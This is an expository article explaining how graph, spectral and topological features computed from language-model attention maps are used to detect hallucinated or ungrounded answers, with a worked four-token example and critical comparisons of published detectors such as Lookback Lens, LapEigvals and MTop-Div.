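# Graph and topological features of attention as signs of ungrounded generation

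## Attention maps, graphs and two kinds of hallucination

Graph and topological features of attention are numbers that researchers compute from a language model's inner workings to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the text the model was working from. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at every step it draws on some parts of the earlier text more than others. The proportions it draws from each part form a table. Since 2025, several research groups have treated this table as a network and measured its shape to find out whether that shape can show that an answer has no basis in its source.

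If a sentence in a summary comes from the article, the model should have drawn on the article while writing it. If a detail isn't in the article, the model may have drawn mostly on its own previous words. A detector based on this idea takes little extra computation because the model computes the attention map anyway, and it needs no web search or additional answers to compare with the first.

### From tokens to an attention map

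A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, splits "Ballad" into "Ball" and "ad". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, which are the parts of the model that move information between tokens.

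An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights fill row i of the attention map, so entry (i, j) is the weight token i gives to token j. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This rule, the causal mask, puts zeros everywhere above the diagonal, so the map is lower triangular. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

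Here is an attention map small enough to work through by hand. Tokens 1 and 2 belong to the prompt, and tokens 3 and 4 belong to the response.

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 (prompt) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 (prompt) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 3 (response) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| from token 4 (response) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

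Token 1 has nothing before it, so it gives all its weight to itself. Token 4 gives 0.7 to token 1 and 0.1 each to tokens 2, 3 and 4. The diagonal entries (1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1) are the self-attention weights, which each token gives itself.

How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. The head's output for token 4 is 0.7 times the first value vector plus 0.1 times each of the other three. Suppose the first value vector has length 0.1 and the second has length 5. Token 1 then contributes a vector of length 0.07 and token 2 one of length 0.5, although token 1 has seven times the weight. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) base part of their argument in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* on this point. Features computed from the attention map alone don't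 take the value vectors into account.

Real maps are far larger. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) count 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,600 in the 13-billion-parameter version. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head of the smaller model has about half a million weights on and below the diagonal, or about 500 million across all heads. Every feature in this literature reduces these weights to something a simple classifier can use.

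In most attention heads, a few tokens receive far more attention than their meaning could justify. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it is usually the marker that opens the text. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens, which is the average of its column from the diagonal down. Token 1 in the small map scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.7, while tokens 2, 3 and 4 score 0.27, 0.15 and 0.1. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Binkowski and colleagues found that the top-scoring token is almost always in the prompt, as one would expect of the opening marker. The marker's value vector tends to be short, so a head can put most of its weight there and change very little. Row 4 of the small map puts 0.8 of its weight on the prompt, and nearly all of that goes to the sink. A large share of attention on the prompt is therefore weak evidence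 that the model is using the prompt's content.

A copying head, or induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. If a supplied article mentions the Discovery Channel and the answer has just reached the word "Discovery", a copying head attends to "Channel" in the article and makes that word more likely to come next. Such heads might therefore behave differently when an answer departs from its source.

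### The map as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, and an attention map is commonly read as a graph in one of two ways. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, keep the direction and the weights. Each token is a node, and an arrow from token i to token j is labelled with the attention weight. The small map becomes four nodes in a row. Each has a loop to itself, and six arrows point backwards: from 2 to 1 (0.6), from 3 to 1 and 2 (0.5 and 0.3), and from 4 to 1, 2 and 3 (0.7, 0.1 and 0.1).

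Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, drop the direction and put 1 minus the attention weight on each edge, so that strong attention means a short distance. The distances in the small map are:

- 0.3 between tokens 1 and 4
- 0.4 between tokens 1 and 2
- 0.5 between tokens 1 and 3
- 0.7 between tokens 2 and 3
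- 0.9 between tokens 2 and 4, and also between 3 and 4

These are distances only in a loose sense, because an indirect route can be shorter than the direct one. The direct distance from 2 to 4 is 0.9, but the route through 1 totals 0.7.

Treating the attention map as a directed graph lets us describe it with spectral graph theory. The degree of a node is the total weight on its edges. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so the total a token gives out is fixed and only the total it receives varies (2.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in the small map). The Laplacian is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, minus the matrix of weights. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix stretches some vector without turning it. For an ordinary undirected graph, the number of Laplacian eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the graph. Small non-zero eigenvalues point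 to bottlenecks, where only weak connections hold two parts together. Binkowski and colleagues suspected that hallucinations go with some blockage in the flow of information, so their LapEigvals detector uses Laplacian eigenvalues as its input. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so those of the small attention map itself are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

The undirected reading leads to topology, which studies how things are connected. A connected component is a group of nodes that edges join into one piece. A cycle is a closed loop of edges. A spanning tree connects all the nodes without any cycle, and the minimum spanning tree does so with the least total edge length. In the small map, the minimum spanning tree consists of the edges from token 1 to each other token, and its length is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2.

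Whether two tokens count as connected depends on the cut-off. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeTD* that nobody knows the right cut-off and that a tiny change in a weight can add or remove an edge. Persistent homology avoids the choice by using every cut-off. It starts with the four tokens and no edges, then raises a threshold from zero and adds each edge when the threshold reaches its length. This growing sequence of graphs is called a filtration. The four tokens start as separate components. Token 4 joins token 1 at 0.3, token 2 joins them at 0.4, and token 3 joins at 0.5, leaving one component. The barcode has a bar for each component, running from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it merges into another. Here the bars are 0 to 0.3, 0 to 0.4, 0 to 0.5, and one that never ends. The finite bars add up to 1.2, the length of the minimum spanning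 tree, because the edges that merge components are the edges of the tree.

Cycles also get bars. A cycle appears when an edge closes it and disappears when later edges divide it into triangles, which count as filled in. The edge between tokens 2 and 3 closes a cycle through token 1 at 0.7, but this cycle is already a triangle, so it leaves no bar. A cycle needs at least four tokens to leave one. Bazarova and colleagues build their score, MTop-Div, from the bars that measure how weakly the response is connected to the prompt.

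### Ungrounded answers and wrong answers

The word "hallucination" covers two faults that can occur separately. An answer is ungrounded if it contains content that the source text in the prompt does not support, even if that content is true. An answer is wrong if it disagrees with a reference answer or fails a test, whether or not the prompt included a source text.

An ungrounded answer may still be correct. In one example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied material, a model describing a restaurant from a business listing adds that it takes credit cards, which the listing does not mention. Most restaurants do take them, but the annotators still mark the claim as a hallucination, with an extra tag for possible truth. Niu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that models often get such details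 wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and that developers usually tell the model to keep to its sources.

An answer can also be grounded but wrong, for example if the supplied passage misprints the year of a battle and the answer repeats the error. When a trivia question comes with no passage, an answer can be wrong but has no source to be faithful to.

Other authors draw the same distinction in different terms. Chuang and colleagues use "contextual hallucination" for cases where the supplied text contains the right facts but the model still gets them wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality, and divide unfaithful content into content that contradicts the source and content that can't be confirmed from it. They also note that all factually wrong answers are unfaithful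 if the source is accurate. In the example of the misprinted battle the source is inaccurate, so an answer can be faithful to it and still be factually wrong.

With attention features, success on one kind of label is little evidence of success on the other. Groundedness is a relation between prompt and response, and the attention map has entries relating the two, but no entry represents the facts that make a trivia answer true or false. A detector might still pick up wrong answers, perhaps because the model processes shaky recall differently from firm recall, but that would need its own explanation and evidence.

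Even for ungrounded answers, the link with attention is weaker than it first appears. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the source passage says that 3D ultrasound scans work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model answers that one should book between weeks 20 and 32 for the best pictures. This clearly contradicts the passage, but the wrong numbers come from the passage, so there is no obvious reason why a measure of how much the answer draws on it would detect the error. However, unsupported additions were much more common in the collection than contradictions, and the intuition about attention is most plausible for additions.

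### How answers get their labels

To test a detector, researchers need answers already labeled as hallucinated or sound. The labels come from human annotators, from a second language model or, when the answers are programs, from running the code. Each method mislabels some answers, and those errors affect the detector's measured success.

Human annotation is imperfect because it is hard to read a long source closely enough to catch one invented detail. In RAGTruth, two annotators labelled every response. They agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination in 91.8% of responses, and on where the hallucination lay in 78.8% of the marked passages. Chen and colleagues, whose sources run to as many as 94,000 characters, trained 18 annotators in two rounds and still found that a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, accuracy rose to 89%, so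 the team collected up to six votes per item. Some disagreements are about convention, and more careful reading cannot settle them. For example, business listings in RAGTruth sometimes leave a field empty, and some models treat an empty field for outdoor seating as "no outdoor seating". Niu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, but tagged it so that others could decide differently.

Using a language model as judge is cheaper, and most of the attention literature does so. The judge gets the question, the answer and either the source text or a reference answer, and returns a verdict. Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark hallucinated stretches in summaries and answers, and on 70 summaries human readers agreed with it 97% of the time. On the long sources used by Chen and colleagues, a judge model matched the human-verified labels in only 74.9% of cases. Short articles and a small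 number of checks clearly make for an easier test. A judge's errors are also systematic. When Chen and colleagues evaluated a detector that was itself a prompted language model, it matched 93.0% of the labels from a judge model but 73.8% of the human-verified ones. Presumably the two models made the same errors on hard cases, and the benchmark counted those shared errors as correct.

An older shortcut uses ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between two texts, to flag an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule with human verdicts on 200 answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed. Humans found 40.1% of the answers flagged by ROUGE to be incorrect, compared with 73.6% of those flagged by the judge. The choice of labels also affects how well a hallucination detector scores.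 One simple uncertainty measure had an AUROC (a score explained below, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's.

Refusals can also distort a detector's score. A model that replies that it does not know has asserted nothing false, but *The Illusion of Progress* follows a common practice and counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector can then score better by recognising stock phrases of apology. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues gave their judge a separate "rejected" class for such replies.

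Code is labelled by running it on test inputs. Voronkova and colleagues define a hallucination in code as a program that does not do what the prompt asked, so their labels measure correctness rather than grounding. Test results are objective in a way that a reader's judgment is not, but their accuracy depends on the tests. Voronkova and colleagues note that tests may not exist, may be incomplete, may require too many resources, or may be unsafe to run. Of these problems, incomplete tests are the one that corrupts labels, because a faulty program that passes is labelled correct. A failed test also doesn't show whether the model ignored the specification or understood it and made a logical error. By their count, about 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors.

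### Probes, scores and AUROC

Most detectors in this field are probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a label such as "hallucinated" from a model's internal quantities. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Hidden-state probes use the activation vectors, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and ignore the attention maps, so they are the natural baseline for attention-based detectors. Chuang and colleagues, for instance, trained hidden-state probes on layers 24, 28 and 32 of a 32-layer model to see whether a detector using attention could match them.

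AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for sound answers. AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, which helps when comparing datasets but makes it a misleading guide to practical use. If one answer in fifty is hallucinated, most of the alarms from a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be false.

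A trained probe needs labelled answers, and Chuang and colleagues estimate that theirs needs roughly one to two thousand. Other detectors compute a fixed score without training. This makes them easier to use on a new model or task but usually weaker, and Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues rightly caution against comparing the two kinds directly. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Bazarova and colleagues call their method training-free, but it uses a small labelled set to choose up to ten attention heads, then averages over them to get the final score. A score that uses only one layer raises the same issue, because someone has to choose the layer, and the proper way to do that uses labels.

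### AttentionScore and the lookback ratio

Two simpler attention measures came out in 2024, before the graph methods, and nearly every later detector has one or both as a baseline.

In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues observe that a model which invents a fact in one answer often gets it right in another. They infer that the model's internal state should differ between the true version and the false one, and they look for a single number, quick to compute, that might reflect the difference. They use AttentionScore, which is the logarithm of the determinant of the attention map, divided by the number of tokens. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so AttentionScore is the average logarithm of the self-attention weights. For the small map it is (ln 1 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1) / 4, or about −1.21.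 In a real model one averages the score over all the heads of a layer. Computing it for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds per answer. If the model that wrote the answer is closed, one can run the finished text through an open model and use that model's maps.

A higher score should mean a hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a short article about a dinosaur documentary, one with the true title, "The Ballad of Big Al", and one with a false title, "The Song of Big Al". Over the words of the title, the logarithms average −5.85 in the true version and −5.42 in the false one, which corresponds to typical self-attention weights of about 0.29% and 0.44%. The example doesn't explain why an invented word should attend to itself more. A later study of reasoning models, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025),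 interprets the same quantity in the opposite way, proposing that strong self-attention suggests coherent reasoning and that weak self-attention may signal hallucination. Since the measure can be given either interpretation, the rationale offers little support for using a high score as a sign of hallucination.

AttentionScore also depends on text length, even after dividing by the number of tokens, because a later token's attention is spread over more predecessors. If attention were spread evenly, token i's weight on itself would be 1/i, and the score would be about −3.64 for a text of 100 tokens and −5.91 for one of 1,000. Shorter texts would look more hallucinated simply because they are shorter. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) altered correct answers in controlled ways, and their results are consistent with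 this length effect. Across three subjects, the score had an AUROC of 0.83 for answers cut short and 0.08 for answers repeated several times with conflicting numbers. The AUROC was highest for answers that belonged to a different question (0.96), and only 0.60 for plain factual errors at the most severe level.

The lookback ratio has a clearer rationale. Chuang and colleagues reason that attention is easier to interpret than other internal quantities because it shows how much weight the model gives to each part of the text. If a model gives little weight to the supplied document and more to its own words, it may be making things up. For each head and each new token, they average the attention on the prompt tokens and, separately, on the response tokens written so far. The lookback ratio is the first average divided by the sum of the two. It runs from 0 to 1, and attention spread evenly over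 all the tokens gives 0.5.

The weights come from the row of the preceding token, as *LEMON* (2026) spells out, because that is the row the model has just computed when it chooses the next one. Token 4 of the small map therefore depends on row 3. The prompt average is (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4, the response average is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A fifth token would depend on row 4 and get 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which looks like better grounding. But most of that weight lies on token 1, the sink. Leave token 1 out and the ratio for the fifth token falls to 0.5, no better than even attention. (Anyone comparing papers should know that Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz print the fraction with the response average on top, so that a high value there means little attention to the prompt.)

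Lookback Lens, the detector, averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages into a logistic regression. The learned coefficients showed that a high ratio went with sound text in some heads, as expected, but in others a low ratio did, meaning more attention to the model's own words. Both groups mattered for detection. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the second group keeps the answer consistent with itself. That is plausible, but it means that a higher ratio indicates better grounding only in some heads, and identifying those heads requires labels.

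Both measures discard most of the attention map. AttentionScore uses only the diagonal, which holds four of the ten non-zero entries in the small example. The lookback ratio reduces each row to two averages, so it cannot distinguish a token that attends to one prompt word from one that spreads the same total weight over a hundred. LapEigvals uses the column totals as well as the diagonal, and MTop-Div uses the distances between individual tokens.

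## What spectral and curvature features compute

The LapEigvals detector starts from a Laplacian that differs from the textbook kind in how it defines a token's degree. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues keep the direction of attention, so a token's degree could be based on either the attention it gives or the attention it receives. The attention a token gives always adds up to 1, so they use the attention it receives. They divide this by the number of tokens able to attend to the token, which keeps the degree from growing with the length of the text. This degree is the same quantity as the sink score. The Laplacian L is D − A, where D has the degrees on its diagonal and A is the attention map.

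### Why only the diagonal matters

The causal mask puts zeros above the diagonal of A, and D is zero off its diagonal, so L is lower triangular. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which L − λI has determinant zero, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L − λI is also lower triangular, so its first row has at most one non-zero entry, the one on the diagonal. The determinant is that entry times the determinant of the block left after deleting the first row and column. That block is lower triangular as well, so repeating the step gives the product of the diagonal entries. The product is zero exactly when λ equals a diagonal entry of L, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of L, whatever the entries below the diagonal are.

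The diagonal entry for a token is its degree minus its self-attention weight. Here is the arithmetic for the small map from the previous section.

| Token | Attention received | Tokens able to attend to it | Degree (sink score) | Self-attention weight | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.267 | 0.4 | −0.133 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
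| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues pointed out that this saves an expensive eigendecomposition. In the later paper on attention sinks, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz drew the further conclusion that each eigenvalue is a sink score discounted by self-attention. (They print the divisor as T − i for token i of T, which would mean dividing by zero for the last token. The count in the earlier paper, which amounts to T − i + 1, avoids this.)

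A token's eigenvalue is positive exactly when later tokens give it more attention, on average, than it gives itself. Tokens 3 and 4 give token 2 an average of 0.2, and token 2 gives itself 0.4, so its eigenvalue is negative. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention weight is 1 and its eigenvalue is never positive. The last token receives attention only from itself, so its eigenvalue is always 0.

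LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it will tend to drop the strongest sink, usually the marker that opens the text, and keep tokens further along that later text attends to. In a head where the marker takes 70% of the attention, its eigenvalue is −0.3, while most tokens in a long text have eigenvalues close to zero. The marker stays in only if it takes nearly all the attention, which raises its eigenvalue towards zero, or if the text is so short that LapEigvals keeps every eigenvalue.

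The usual interpretation of Laplacian eigenvalues doesn't carry over either. In an ordinary Laplacian every row sums to zero, which is why the zero eigenvalues count the separate pieces of the graph. Here, each row sums to the token's sink score minus 1, which is −0.3 for the first row of the example and −0.9 for the last. There is always a zero eigenvalue, but it comes from the last token and doesn't reflect how connected the graph is. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, object that Laplacian eigenvalues also reflect properties such as the number of spanning trees, which is true of the ordinary Laplacian but not of the eigenvalues in LapEigvals. Those eigenvalues don't measure bottlenecks between groups of tokens either, although a suspicion about bottlenecks was the reason for using a Laplacian.

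### From eigenvalues to the input of a probe

For each head, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues sort the eigenvalues and keep the k largest, trying values of k from 5 to 100. The text must contain at least k tokens. They use every head in every layer because earlier work on hidden states found that picking the right layer is difficult and that using all layers works better. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 102,400 numbers per answer when k is 100. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the examples vary most, reduces these to 512, and a logistic regression uses those to make the prediction.

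LapEigvals is compared with two simpler inputs. The first is the k largest eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which are the k largest self-attention weights in descending order. The largest is the same in every head and for every answer, because the first token's self-attention weight is always 1. The second is the log-determinant of each head's attention map, which AttentionScore is based on and which equals the sum of the logarithms of the head's self-attention weights. All three inputs depend on the diagonal of a triangular matrix, but LapEigvals also includes the average attention that each token receives.

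Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz argue that the log-determinant also depends indirectly on sinks. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so weight on a sink leaves less for the token itself, and smaller self-attention weights lower the log-determinant. This is correct, but attention to any other token has the same effect. A token with a self-attention weight of 0.1 contributes the same amount whether the other 0.9 goes to one sink or is spread over ninety different words.

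### What these features leave out

None of the three inputs depends on which token attends to which. Suppose token 3 of the small map gives 0.6 and 0.2 to the two prompt tokens instead of 0.5 and 0.3, and token 4 gives them 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.7 and 0.1. Both response tokens now attend to the prompt differently, but each prompt token receives the same total and no self-attention weight has changed, so the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, the eigenvalues of the map and the log-determinant all stay the same.

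Sorting also discards which token each eigenvalue belongs to. An eigenvalue of 0.05 might come from a name that the answer keeps returning to, and the features would be identical whether that name was in the source passage or the model had just made it up. LapEigvals has no input that marks where the prompt ends and the response begins, whereas the lookback ratio is purely a comparison of the two. So if LapEigvals detects ungrounded answers, it must do so indirectly, through some difference in how concentrated the attention is.

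The eigenvalues also depend on text length, even after dividing by the number of tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the eigenvalue of the token halfway through would be about −0.006 in a 100-token text and −0.0006 in a 1,000-token text, because each weight is a smaller share of its row in a longer text. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) also lists LapEigvals among the features that depend on text length, because of its degrees.

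### Symmetrised graphs

One way to get eigenvalues that depend on the whole graph is to drop the direction of attention. This means averaging the attention map with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), so that the edge between two tokens has the same weight both ways, and then forming the ordinary Laplacian. In the small map, token 4 attends to token 1 with weight 0.7 and token 1 does not attend to token 4, so the edge between them has weight 0.35. The Laplacian is no longer triangular, so the weights off the diagonal affect its eigenvalues. Each token's attention weight on itself, on which LapEigvals relies heavily, now cancels out because it appears both in the token's degree and in the matrix subtracted from the degrees.

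The symmetrised Laplacian of the small map has eigenvalues 0, 0.47, 0.62 and 1.21. With the altered rows for tokens 3 and 4, which left LapEigvals unchanged, these eigenvalues become 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. The second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, is the standard measure of how well connected a graph is.

Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, uses a symmetrised graph of this kind, but combines all the heads of a layer into one graph before computing anything. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, applies the same construction to agents that call outside software, and weights each head by its total attention. Each row sums to 1, so every head's total equals the number of tokens and the weighting gives a plain average. Averaging loses the differences between heads. In a layer of 32 heads,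 a copying head that attends to one exact word in the source contributes only 1/32 of the graph.

Of Noël's measures, only the Fiedler value comes from attention alone. The others combine the graph with the model's activation vectors:

- Dirichlet energy takes the squared distance between the activation vectors of each pair of tokens, multiplies it by the weight of the edge between them, and adds up the results. It is low when tokens with strong links have similar vectors.
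- Smoothness, in the 2026 paper, rescales this energy and subtracts it from 1, so that a value near 1 means that strongly linked tokens are alike. The "smoothness index" of the 2025 paper is the energy divided by the total squared length of the vectors, so there a high value means the opposite.
- The high-frequency energy ratio rewrites the activations as a combination of the Laplacian's eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little across strong edges and those with large eigenvalues change a lot. The ratio is the share of the activations' squared length that falls on the second group, for which the 2026 paper takes the upper half.
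- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the squared length is spread over all the eigenvectors.

*Geometry of Reason* (2026) uses a nearly identical set of measures to judge whether mathematical reasoning is valid. Every measure in these papers except the Fiedler value depends on activation vectors, so a good result with any of the others is not yet evidence about attention. The activations alone might carry the signal, and a hidden-state probe on the same answers would be the natural way to check.

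*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a symmetrised graph, and the results it reports for "LapEigvals" are for a different feature from the original. It adapts the method to work across models with different numbers of heads. It takes the part of each attention map that covers a selected set of answer tokens, symmetrises it, and builds a normalised Laplacian, which divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two tokens' degrees. It keeps the smallest non-trivial eigenvalues, where the original keeps the largest, and replaces the separate heads of a layer with a mean and a standard deviation. *CHORD* says that this preserves the key idea of the method, which is loosely true because the input is still a graph spectrum, but little else about the calculation is the same. The graph leaves out the prompt, and the eigenvalues depend on connections that the original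 ignores.

Symmetrising also removes information about the direction of attention. Dahlem and colleagues prove that a feature computed from the spectrum of the symmetrised matrix, or from singular values, is the same for a matrix and its transpose. In their smallest example, which has two tokens and a single unit of attention, every such feature has the same value whether the attention runs from the first token to the second or from the second to the first. This matters less for the causal models in this literature, because the mask already fixes the direction of every edge, and the transpose of a causal map would have tokens attending to words that the model has not yet written. Dahlem and colleagues count LapEigvals among the features that their theorem covers, but LapEigvals as Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues define it isn't symmetrised, and transposing the small map changes its eigenvalues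 from −0.3, −0.133, −0.05 and 0 to 0, 0.1, 0.133 and 0.15. The theorem does apply to the version in *CHORD* and to Noël's Fiedler value.

### Singular values

The other way to take account of every entry in the attention map A is to use its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. They measure how much the map stretches vectors in different directions.

Their weakness is that a single sink can dominate them, as *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) shows. If all n tokens attended only to the first, the largest squared singular value would be n and the others zero. In the small map, the largest accounts for 92% of the total of 2.42. This makes it hard to distinguish a head that sends all its attention to a sink from one that sends most of it there but still moves useful information with the rest.

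Viganò and colleagues correct for this by weighting each token by the attention it receives, which means dividing each column of the attention map by the square root of its total before taking singular values. Dahlem and colleagues derive the same normalised matrix in a different way, and their eigenvalues are the squares of Viganò and colleagues' singular values. With this normalisation, the largest value is always 1. It belongs to the vector that has the same value for every token. Any attention map leaves that vector unchanged because the map's rows sum to 1, so the largest value carries no information about the text.

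The second eigenvalue, about 0.19 in the small map, is more useful. Viganò and colleagues split a head's output into an average shared by all tokens and a remainder that differs between them, and prove that the second eigenvalue limits the size of the remainder. In the small map, at most 19% of the squared variation between value vectors can survive the step. If the limit is close to zero, every token gets almost the same output, so the head passes on hardly any token-specific information. Viganò and colleagues summarise the whole spectrum with the participation ratio, the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which they express as a share of the number of tokens. Before dividing by the number of tokens, the ratio is about 1.7 effective directions for the small map, compared with 1.2 for the uncorrected version.

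They also checked how closely various summaries follow the sink score across the heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The log-determinant and the uncorrected participation ratio clearly followed it. An entropy computed from the diagonal of the LapEigvals Laplacian followed it least, which they attributed to the division in the Laplacian's degrees. A summary of that diagonal therefore need not follow the sink scores, even though they are one of the diagonal's two components.

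Dahlem and colleagues use the second singular value to estimate conductance, which directly measures bottlenecks. When a graph is divided into two parts, the edge weight crossing between them can be divided by the total degree of the smaller part. Conductance is the lowest value of this ratio over all possible divisions. Finding it exactly is infeasible for graphs of realistic size, but the Cheeger inequality relates it to the second singular value. The gap between 1 and that value is at most twice the conductance and at least half its square, so a second singular value close to 1 guarantees a bottleneck. Their graph has two nodes for each token, one for giving attention and one for receiving it. If every token in a head attends only to itself, the graph splits into separate pairs and its conductance is zero.

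### Curvature, outgoingness and joint entropy

Jalilifard and colleagues look for bottlenecks by scoring each edge with Forman-Ricci curvature, which is meant to be low when information has no other route. The score uses each token's out-degree, the total attention it gives to other tokens. (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues use the same term for the attention a token receives, because information flows from it to the tokens that attend to it.) For an edge with attention weight w between tokens u and v, the curvature is the sum of the two out-degrees minus a penalty. Each other edge out of u, with weight w′, adds u's out-degree times the square root of w/w′ to the penalty, and the other edges out of v contribute in the same way. The penalty is large when the edge is much stronger than these other edges.

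In the small map, tokens 3 and 4 have out-degrees of 0.8 and 0.9. The edge from 4 to 3 has weight 0.1, and the other edges out of the two tokens are at least as strong, so the penalty is a moderate 2.06 and the curvature is 1.7 − 2.06 = −0.36. The edge from 4 to 1 has weight 0.7, and the two edges beside it have weights of only 0.1, which raises the penalty to 4.76. Token 1 has an out-degree of zero, so the curvature is 0.9 − 4.76 = −3.86, by far the lowest in the map. However, token 1 is the sink, and a head can attend to a sink as a way of doing almost nothing. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot clearly separate harmful bottlenecks from sinks that serve a purpose.

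The paper computes the full curvature only to compare hallucinated and sound answers in the last five layers of each model. The detector uses two substitutes because the full calculation is slow on long texts and edge-by-edge scores would make the number of inputs depend on answer length.

One substitute, which they call outgoingness, leaves out the penalty and keeps only the sum of the two tokens' out-degrees. They don't specify whether a token's attention to itself counts towards its out-degree, but their interpretation requires excluding it, because they take a low score to mean that tokens are focused on themselves. If self-attention counted, every out-degree would be 1 and every edge would score 2. Without it, a token's out-degree is 1 minus its self-attention weight, and an edge's outgoingness is 2 minus the sum of its two tokens' self-attention weights.

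Outgoingness therefore also depends only on the diagonal of the attention map. The six edges of the small map have scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7, which can all be calculated from the self-attention weights 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The detector uses the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of these scores in each head. Because the softmax gives every earlier token some weight, every pair of tokens has an edge, so the percentiles depend only on the diagonal. One version of the detector adds each head's average self-attention weight, which comes from the diagonal too.

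Jalilifard and colleagues interpret high outgoingness as broad sharing of context, but the formula doesn't support that interpretation. Token 4 has the highest out-degree in the small map, yet more than three quarters of its attention to other tokens goes to the sink. Its out-degree would be the same if that attention were split equally among the other three tokens.

The other substitute, joint entropy, does distinguish these cases. It is the Shannon entropy of the probability distribution over edges formed by dividing every attention weight in a head by their total. Shannon entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm, so it is low when a few edges have most of the weight and highest when all edges have equal weight. With self-attention weights left out, the small map has an entropy of 1.58, out of a possible 1.79. If token 4 divided its 0.9 equally among the other tokens,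 no self-attention weight would change, but the entropy would rise to 1.75.

Jalilifard and colleagues propose entropy as a substitute for the curvature penalty that takes less compute, because an even distribution of attention gives both the highest entropy and the lowest penalty. This justification is weak, because two measures can have the same best case but give different rankings for all the others. Entropy is better treated as a separate feature that measures how widely a head spreads its attention, regardless of where the attention goes. If token 4 gave 0.7 to token 2 and 0.1 to the sink, instead of the other way round, the entropy would be the same, although the head would now be drawing on a word of the prompt.

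They also describe their features as independent of response length. The number of features is fixed, but the entropy grows with the length of the text because a longer text has more edges to spread the weight over. The maximum entropy is about 8.5 for 100 tokens and 13.1 for 1,000.

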